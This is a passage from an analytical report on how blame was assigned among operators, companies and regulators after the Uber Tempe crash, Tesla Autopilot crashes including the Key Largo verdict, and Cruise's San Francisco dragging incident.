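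All of these readings are fair, but none is complete. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, favored the structural one. According to FenderBender's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019), he called the actions of both the machine and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" at Uber. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg criticized Vasquez, Herzberg, Uber and NHTSA in a statement attached to the report. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, but news outlets can still cover them.

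### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. People and machines shared control in both cases, but much of the blame fell on the human operators.

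Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency, then made the job harder. In the fall of 2017 it cut the crew from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars, and gave the remaining operator the task of recording unusual events on a tablet. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so managers knew about the problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of Vasquez, the operator in the crash, before it happened. The company had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

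Vasquez had also completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and people get worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more reliable. Consumer Reports (2019) concluded that without effective monitoring of the driver, any human in such a car is "being set up to fail".

But Vasquez broke a rule she knew about. Uber prohibited phone use in a moving test car, had trained her for at least three weeks, and had taught operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Investigators found no sign of fatigue or impairment. Streaming a show for the whole trip also differs from the wandering attention that supervision tends to produce. Elish's term describes people with limited control, but Vasquez could have overridden the machine at once with the steering wheel or brake pedal. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg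 and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

This objection refutes any claim that Vasquez was blameless, but it is a weaker reason to excuse Uber. She can have deserved her conviction and still have taken blame that belonged to the company. The NTSB's calculation also probably makes the system look slightly better than it was, because it describes someone driving the car. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely when the software had misclassified something. With no signal that the software was misclassifying what lay ahead, an attentive operator might have spent part of those two to four seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake, though she would probably still have had time at least to reduce the impact.

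Uber's later changes strengthen the case against it. The company stopped road testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, each car carried two operators and a camera that reported inattention to a supervisor. The software kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer held back emergency braking. Uber had earlier treated a radar conflict with Volvo's braking system as a reason to do without that system. It took nine months to change its radar frequency so that the system could stay on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

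### What became of the six recommendations

None of the NTSB's recommendations concerned punishing or retraining Vasquez. All six asked organizations to change how they managed or supervised testing.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment report from anyone testing on public roads | Declined in 2020; open with an "unacceptable response" in April 2026 |
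| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including plans for monitoring operators | Declined in 2020; open with an "unacceptable response" in April 2026 |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require a testing application with a plan for crash risk and operator inattention | Open and awaiting a response in April 2026 |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before the state grants permits | Open and awaiting a response in April 2026 |
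| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the measures proposed for Arizona | Closed in December 2020 as "acceptable action" |
| H-19-52 | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The latest ratings for the four open recommendations come from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. Arizona's ratings have not changed since at least February 2021, when the NTSB (2021) listed them in comments to NHTSA. Neither of the two recommendations that the board has closed required a government to adopt a binding rule. One asked an association to encourage its members. The other was addressed to Uber, which had left the business. Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell its automated-vehicle division to Aurora, another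 developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the 2024 closing date for Uber's recommendation but not the reason it was closed.

In a letter of March 6, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory, mainly because developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety. It called voluntary disclosure the best and quickest route to transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to rate this response as acceptable, but the board refused. The board had already pointed out that only 16 companies had submitted a voluntary report, while California alone had issued 62 testing permits, and that the reports varied widely in detail.

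NHTSA was entitled to decline. Many such refusals concern cost, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*, because federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of safety regulations, while the NTSB can make recommendations without doing so. In 2021 NHTSA did order companies to report crashes. In January 2025 it proposed a broader, voluntary oversight scheme in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. As of April 2026, according to the NTSB, there were still no federal requirements for managing the risks of testing automated vehicles on public roads.

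### Arizona, Pennsylvania and Congress

Arizona had welcomed automated vehicles before the crash. A 2015 executive order allowed testing without an application. Another, signed on March 1, 2018, required companies testing vehicles with no one inside to tell the state in writing that the vehicles met a few basic conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements, and Uber did not have to file one because its cars carried operators.

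On March 26, eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing. He called video of the crash "disturbing and alarming" and said that Uber had failed to put public safety first. He was blaming the company for negligence a week after the police chief had suggested that it was not at fault. But the suspension applied only to Uber, and the NTSB pointed out in 2019 that other developers could go on testing in Arizona in the same way that Uber had. In October 2018 Ducey set up a research institute that would also recommend policy.

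In March 2021 Ducey signed House Bill 2813, a law on automated vehicles that put much of the executive orders' approach into statute. It permits driverless operation if a company submits a plan for dealing with police and emergency services and states that its vehicles meet certain conditions, such as being able to stop safely after a failure. It did not introduce the expert review of testing plans that the NTSB had recommended.

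Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded differently. In July 2018 its transportation department published guidance under which developers describe how they will train operators and deal with fatigue and inattention. A developer testing above 25 mph must either put a second person in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. Members of the task force that wrote the guidance told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced it. This is the clearest evidence that the crash shaped a government's policy, because the officials involved said so and the guidance addresses Uber's failings. The policy was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied for and received permits. The task force had existed since 2016, so some guidance would probably have appeared without the crash.

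In Congress, the crash's main effect may have been to help stop two bills on automated vehicles. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, the next month. Both would have prevented states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles and let NHTSA exempt many more vehicles from existing safety standards. They would also have required manufacturers to submit safety reports, although the House bill would not have let NHTSA delay testing while it reviewed them. The Senate bill never reached a floor vote, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

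The Senate bill already had opponents, and the crash gave them a powerful example. Several Democratic senators had written to the committee's leaders about the bill's safety provisions only days before Herzberg died, and some also objected that companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration. The bill's failure does not show that pressure for regulation had faded. It left the states free to set stricter rules, but it also ended the best chance of a federal reporting requirement like the one the NTSB later recommended.

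### Did blaming the operator reduce the pressure for rules?

The order of events partly supports the suspicion. Prosecutors ruled out charges against Uber before anyone charged Vasquez, and Arizona passed its permissive law while she was awaiting trial. NHTSA also emphasized the human operator in its first response to the NTSB report. According to Claims Journal, it promised to review the recommendations and told the public that all vehicles then on the road required an attentive operator.

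Earlier policy explains the outcome at least as well. Arizona had chosen light regulation in 2015, and NHTSA's guidance had been voluntary since 2016. When NHTSA formally declined the recommendations, it cited the lack of agreed evaluation methods and did not mention Vasquez's conduct. Pennsylvania's response is harder to explain with the theory. The state issued its guidance a month after the police published the streaming records, when attention to the operator was at its height, and asked companies to supervise operators better. Like the NTSB, Pennsylvania officials treated operator distraction as a foreseeable risk of testing.

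To show that the blame mattered, researchers would need evidence that it changed a decision. The most direct evidence would be drafts, emails or testimony in which an official dropped a proposed rule and gave the operator's fault as the reason. Another sign would be a fall in legislators' support for testing rules after the streaming records appeared in June 2018, but the NTSB had disclosed details of Uber's braking design only a month earlier, so the two effects would be hard to separate. An experiment could give people either the operator-error story or the negligence story about Tempe and ask whether they would require permits for testing. Even a clear result would concern public opinion, and in Arizona the governor could have imposed an application process by executive order but did not.

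## Tesla Autopilot and the dispute over driver misuse

Uber trained and paid the person who supervised its test car, whereas Tesla sells its driver-assistance system to customers, whose main preparation is an owner's manual and some on-screen messages. If a driver ignores these instructions and crashes, Tesla can make a strong case that the driver was at fault. But Tesla can also predict that some of its millions of customers will look away, and since 2016 federal officials have increasingly treated that inattention as a problem with the product.

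### Three accounts of the first death

Joshua Brown's death near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 led to three official accounts. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver for crossing in front of Brown's car. NHTSA then investigated Autopilot for a defect. It closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding one, and concluded that Brown could have reacted to the truck if he had been looking.

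With a Tesla engineer's help, NTSB investigators read the car's data to see how Brown had used Autopilot. The system was on for 37.5 minutes of the 40-minute trip, and Brown's hands were off the wheel for 37 of those minutes. He touched the wheel eight times in response to warnings, at most six minutes apart. He could therefore satisfy the warnings while doing almost none of the driving.

In September 2017 the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. The three agencies' accounts are compatible because the highway patrol was applying traffic law, NHTSA was looking for a defect, and the NTSB was looking for ways to prevent future crashes.

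The NTSB asked six carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to get better at detecting when a driver has stopped paying attention. Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash. The board then investigated more Autopilot crashes, and its findings about design became more severe:

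| Crash | Findings about drivers | Findings about design and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Truck driver failed to give way; Tesla driver relied too much on automation | Design allowed long disengagement (contributing factor) |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Inattention and overreliance; use contrary to Tesla's warnings | Design allowed disengagement (part of the probable cause) |
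| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | Autopilot steered out of the lane (part of the probable cause); Tesla monitored the driver ineffectively (contributing factor) |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Truck driver failed to give way; Tesla driver relied too much on automation | Tesla did not restrict where drivers could use the system, and NHTSA had no way to check for such limits (contributing factors) |

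The Delray Beach crash was almost a repeat of Brown's. A Tesla on Autopilot again drove under a trailer crossing its path, killing its driver, Jeremy Banner. The NTSB found the same driver errors in both crashes, but its second report also blamed Tesla and its regulator. This fits Resodihardjo's point that a repeated crisis attracts more blame. By 2020 the NTSB had added a structural story to its operator-error story without withdrawing any criticism of the drivers.

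### How misuse becomes a defect

Foreseeable misuse is misuse that a product's maker could have expected and designed against. In 1975, long before Autopilot, a federal appeals court ruled on General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels failed when owners overloaded them. It held that a vehicle can be defective even if it fails because of owner abuse, as long as the maker could reasonably have foreseen that abuse. NHTSA can therefore order a recall even when every driver involved broke the instructions.

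Product-liability law follows similar reasoning. The Florida court's order sets out two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiff must also show that the defect was a substantial factor in causing the injury, but not that it was the only cause, so a jury can hold a careless driver and a manufacturer responsible for the same crash.

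Florida courts have repeatedly said that a manufacturer is not liable for every foreseeable accident and need not make the safest possible product. Carmakers can foresee speeding, for example, but the law doesn't require them to make it impossible. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the car lacked a practical safeguard and whether that safeguard would have changed the outcome.

Tesla argued that industry guidance left drivers to decide when and where to use a driver-assistance system. It also said its critics wanted a car that tolerated every error. The plaintiffs answered that Cadillac's Super Cruise already prevented drivers from using it on roads it wasn't designed for. OpenAI has since made a similar misuse argument in a lawsuit over the suicide of a ChatGPT user.

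### Crash reports and a recall

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems. A company had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This applied even if the company blamed its customer for the crash. The 30-second window covered crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. In the Key Largo crash, which happened before the order, Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before impact.

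The reports help NHTSA find crashes but are a poor way to compare manufacturers. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, so Tesla learns of crashes that a maker of less connected cars might miss. The reports also omit the miles driven with each system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. NHTSA presented these changes as reducing the burden on companies, and no particular accident or blame story prompted them.

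In 2017 NHTSA had treated a driver's inattention as a reason not to blame the car. In August 2021 it opened a second defect investigation of Autopilot, after Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. This time, according to the Florida court's order, the agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and its control over the car encouraged them to trust it. NHTSA called this a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

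Tesla began a recall of more than two million vehicles in December 2023. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis and said it was acting to resolve the investigation, which left it free to keep blaming drivers in court. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on driver attention and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla limit Autopilot to the kinds of roads it was designed for, but the update did not do this. NHTSA also pointed out that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla that recalled cars had been in 20 crashes since the update. Those crashes are a reason to investigate, but they don't show that the update failed, because crashes would have continued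 even if it had halved the risk. A proper test of the update would compare crashes per mile before and after it.

By July 2026 NHTSA was also investigating how Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla driver-assistance system, performs in poor visibility. It had moved the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. NHTSA would still need to make both an initial and a final decision that a defect exists before it could force a recall. Electrek, a trade news site that is often critical of Tesla, therefore overstates how close the case is when it describes the analysis as one step from a forced recall.

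Officials still blame drivers when the evidence supports it. After a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### California and the name "Autopilot"

A product's name can make misuse easier to foresee. NHTSA concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". It noted that other carmakers tended to use more cautious words such as "assist".

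In 2022 California's DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". This was an advertising case, so the department did not have to prove that either name had caused a crash. An administrative judge found the marketing misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. It announced in February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its licenses. After a fatal crash of a Xiaomi car in 2025, China had also told carmakers to stop using misleading terms for driver assistance.

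The Key Largo case offered only weak evidence that the name "Autopilot" itself confused drivers. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, acknowledged having no study or data to support that opinion. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. If even a few percent of the drivers of two million cars believed this, that would be tens of thousands of people. The survey can't separate the effect of the name from that of Tesla's other publicity.

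Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, supplied much of that publicity. In September 2016, he said he was confident that a Tesla's radar would detect large or dense objects and make the car brake, even if its cameras didn't recognize them. Two days before the Key Largo crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

### The driver and the car in Key Largo

George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, had bought his Model S about three months earlier. In that time, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving, with many of the lockouts less than ten minutes apart. McGee often cleared these lockouts, which the court's order calls "strikeouts", by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, then carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this pattern but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

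On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving at night on a two-lane rural road outside the conditions Tesla's manual gave for Autopilot's steering feature, but the car still let him use it. The car limited his cruising speed to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. After he dropped his phone and reached down for it, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert about them or brake.

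McGee blamed himself at once, telling the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Many drivers might similarly accept responsibility for driving and still count on the car as a backup.

Tesla's defense centered on McGee's admissions. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". It argued that he had overridden the car's cruise control by holding down the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the collision. The parties agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, but disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking.

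The plaintiffs identified three missing safeguards: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla's best evidence came from night tests its expert ran on a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to show that the emergency braking and warning systems of the time could not have coped with a vehicle parked side-on. Judge Beth Bloom admitted those tests but excluded daytime runs at 25 mph as too different from the crash.

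Those tests are not evidence against the argument about road restrictions or driver monitoring. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have had to steer and might not have reached for the phone. Tesla replied that people drop phones and run stop signs in ordinary cars too. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and Cummings agreed that a firm opinion either way would be speculative.

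The strikeouts are stronger evidence because they gave Tesla a record of McGee himself misusing Autopilot, so it did not have to predict that he might. Cummings testified that the safeguards Tesla added in the 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended him from Autopilot on the day of the crash. The link between Musk's promises and the crash is weaker. McGee said the promises had not affected his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had heard them, although he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas hands-free.

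### A divided verdict

Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Key Largo case was harder to defend because the victims were bystanders who had neither agreed to Tesla's terms nor ignored its warnings. In June 2025 Judge Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the main claims of defective design go to trial. She also allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximize profit (Fortune, 2025).

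In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Like the participants in Awad and colleagues' experiments, the jurors blamed the human more, but they also held the carmaker liable, contrary to the researchers' forecast that juries would absolve it. One verdict can't refute that forecast, but it shows that jurors can largely accept an operator-error story and still hold a company liable for large damages.

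The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Whether that sum is lawful depends partly on whether a court compares it with Tesla's share of the compensation or with the full $129 million. Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share, so a limit based on that share would cut it by $72.29 million, to $127.71 million. A limit based on the full amount would leave the award unchanged, since it is only 1.55 times that figure. Tesla has also asked for a one-to-one limit under the US Constitution and for a reduction of the total compensation to $69 million.

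| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three-to-one cap on Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| One-to-one limit on Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
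| Compensation cut to $69 million, with a one-to-one limit | $22.77 million | $22.77 million | $45.54 million |

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Only the last two results in the table would cost Tesla less than that, before interest and legal fees.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had distracted the jury with other accidents, Musk's predictions and a "false narrative of a deliberate coverup" of data from McGee's car. In effect, Tesla accused them of turning a claim about design into an intent story. Tesla pointed out that Bloom had earlier rejected the argument that the company had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But Electrek reports that in October 2025, after Tesla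 filed this motion, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist.

Bloom upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026. She found that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. She also measured the punitive award against the full $129 million, so the three-to-one cap did not reduce it.

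Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) in support of Tesla. They argue that the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for leaving out features that were not standard in 2019 only because it had included Autopilot. On this argument, a company could avoid such liability by offering no driver assistance, and the public would lose safety technology.

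This is a serious concern, but a company could reduce the risk without dropping the technology by limiting where and how people use driver assistance, as Cadillac did. The Chamber's stronger point is about side effects. For example, automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions. That objection applies less to a rule that locks out a driver after repeated warnings.

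Tesla's supporters have a good argument about the cap on punitive damages. The Chamber cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court case in which a jury had found a tobacco company 50% responsible for $300,000 in damages. The court compared the punitive award with the company's $150,000 share. Under Bloom's approach, the Chamber says, a company only 1% responsible for $1 million in harm could owe $3 million in punitive damages on top of its $10,000 share.

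The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, adds that calculating what Tesla owes from the full amount punishes it for McGee's conduct. It also says the plaintiffs gave up a statutory exception for companies that knowingly sell a dangerous product for unreasonable financial gain. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the cap to Tesla's reduced share.

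The foundation also argues that Tesla should owe no punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of misconduct comparable to manslaughter, and the foundation says a company's conduct cannot be that bad if it follows industry standards, works to reduce risks and is mainly a bystander to someone else's recklessness. The foundation relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025 for the Delray Beach crash. The court called Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and noted Tesla's repeated warnings to drivers. The NTSB had faulted Tesla's design in the same crash, but both conclusions can be right, because a design can contribute to a death without its maker's conduct being comparable to manslaughter.

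Bloom treated *Banner* as a pretrial ruling on whether a plaintiff could add a claim for punitive damages, whereas the Key Largo jury had heard all the evidence. The foundation replies that Banner's side had already finished gathering evidence when it asked to add the claim. On the main question of fault, the Key Largo plaintiffs have argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that McGee's conduct would relieve Tesla of liability only if it had been extraordinary. His 23 strikeouts make it hard for Tesla to show this, although they also support its claim that he was unusually reckless.

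The size of the award also matters for regulation. The Chamber argues that the punitive award is excessive, noting that federal vehicle-safety law limits civil penalties to $105 million for a related series of violations. The jury imposed nearly twice that maximum in a case about one crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) listed the appeal as still pending, with the brief of July 9 as the latest entry.

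### Settlements and a failed bill

Tesla has since settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death before it reached a jury, in September 2026, as reported in Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The terms are confidential, according to a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire truck blocking a lane on a California freeway, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, based on the name "Autopilot" and on Musk's statements. Ifeng attributes the settlement to that ruling, but Tesla's motives are not public. A trial would have tested the marketing evidence more directly than the Key Largo case did, because Bloom had dismissed the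 misrepresentation claim there.

Florida's main legislative proposal after the verdict, Senate Bill 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The Republican senator Tom Leek filed the bill. Electrek reports that a firm representing Tesla in the state capital had recently begun lobbying on liability for driver-assistance systems. That shows Tesla's interest, but not that the company wrote the bill or that the verdict prompted it. The bill died in the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, three weeks after Bloom upheld the verdict. Electrek expects senators to reintroduce it in the next session if the punitive award survives the appeal.

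## The Cruise dragging incident and the withheld facts

In Tempe and Key Largo, the person behind the wheel could take the blame. The Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, had nobody inside, so Cruise pointed to the driver of another car, who had started the collision. But the Cruise car then dragged the injured woman about 20 feet, and the company did not mention the dragging to reporters and most officials. Regulators later fined Cruise for that omission but not for the dragging.

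### The collision and the drag

The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger service. At about 9:29 p.m., the woman entered a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. The Nissan driver hit her, throwing her into the next lane in front of the Cruise car, and fled. The police cited both of them but considered the driver most at fault.

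The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the woman and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull out of traffic instead of staying put, so it set off again with the woman underneath and reached about 7 mph. Cruise said that Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired to analyze the crash, also found a mapping error, in which the software did not recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues that it stopped sooner because it had detected interference with a tire.

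The hit-and-run driver's conduct explains why the Cruise car hit the woman but not why it moved again. Cruise initially defended both the car's response before the collision and its movement afterward. In Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023), the company said the car had reacted within 460 milliseconds, faster than most human drivers, and that its cars were designed to pull over after a collision to reduce risk. The reaction time is a good answer to the charge that the car should have avoided her. But the decision to design cars to pull over supports a negligence story, because doing so is dangerous if the car cannot tell that someone is underneath it.

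### Who knew, and what Cruise told them

The first news reports blamed Cruise alone. The fire department's statement described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise already had a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting her, and its executives focused on correcting the press. By 10:04 p.m. employees had made a slowed-down, 21-second version for reporters that did not show the dragging. Shortly after midnight they drafted a background statement saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

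Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone at headquarters knew that night that this was wrong. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, but the photographs did not reach Cruise's database until 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in an internal chat channel with 77 employees that the car had moved after the impact, and confirmed that he believed the woman was underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where the drag was discussed. During the meeting, the chief operating officer messaged six other senior leaders, including Vogt.

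The car's 45-second recording from nine cameras showed the drag. It had been available since 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify employees until 6:28. At 6:45 the senior leaders decided to keep their public statement unchanged and not to show reporters the full recording. An employee wrote afterwards that the leaders were leaning toward not sharing it "unless we're backed into a corner". Cruise's staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" statement into the afternoon, and CNBC and ABC News published versions of it.

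That day Cruise also briefed several public bodies:

| Time on October 3 | Audience | What they saw | What Cruise told them about the drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both) | Mayor's office | Full recording, with connection problems | Nothing |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Part of the recording, which kept freezing or going blank | Nothing |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | Nothing explicit |
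| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | No video; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered it | Nothing |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA, by upload | Full recording | Left to the video |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA, in a written report | No video | Nothing |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transportation agency, police and fire department | Full recording, as many as six times | Confirmed it when asked |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but planned to let "the video speak for itself". NHTSA's staff had not seen the movement, so they could not ask about it. Soon after midday, engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the car's movements, but nobody called NHTSA or the DMV to give them the missing information.

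Only the 3:30 p.m. meeting went as Cruise says it had intended. A fire official asked whether the car had moved again after stopping, and Cruise said yes. Two of the company's representatives were also watching the full recording for the first time, and one compared seeing the car move to a "jolt of lightning".

*Forbes* published the first report of the dragging on October 6, quoting a city supervisor, after Cruise declined to respond. On October 10, Cruise filed a second written report telling NHTSA there were no updates. The CPUC received the recording on October 19, along with a written answer that described the car pulling out of its lane but did not mention the woman beneath it. Cruise published a description of the dragging on October 24 but did not include it in a written crash report to NHTSA until November 3.

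### The DMV's two suspension orders

On October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. The order for the commercial permit, California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), gives two legal grounds. The department determined that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation because they "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" to incidents involving a pedestrian. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement. The order for the driverless testing permit also gives one ground for the driving and one for the omission. The DMV did not allege in either order that Cruise intended to deceive.

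According to the DMV, the video its officials saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video, and CalMatters (2023) reported that the company stood by its statement after hearing the Highway Patrol's response.

Both accounts could be largely true. When Cruise showed DMV officials a six-camera video on October 13, one official said it was not what they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera view. That suggests they had seen at least the start of the full recording on October 3. Most Cruise attendees remembered Wood playing it, and several remembered connection problems. But one Cruise employee agreed with the DMV that Wood had not shown the full recording, and an examination of his computer was inconclusive.

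The officials would probably have noticed the drag if the recording had played through, as people did at the 3:30 p.m. meeting. Some Cruise employees said instead that officials missed it because they had looked away in shock. Either way, Cruise could have prevented the dispute by telling the officials about the drag in one sentence.

### How far to trust a report its subject paid for

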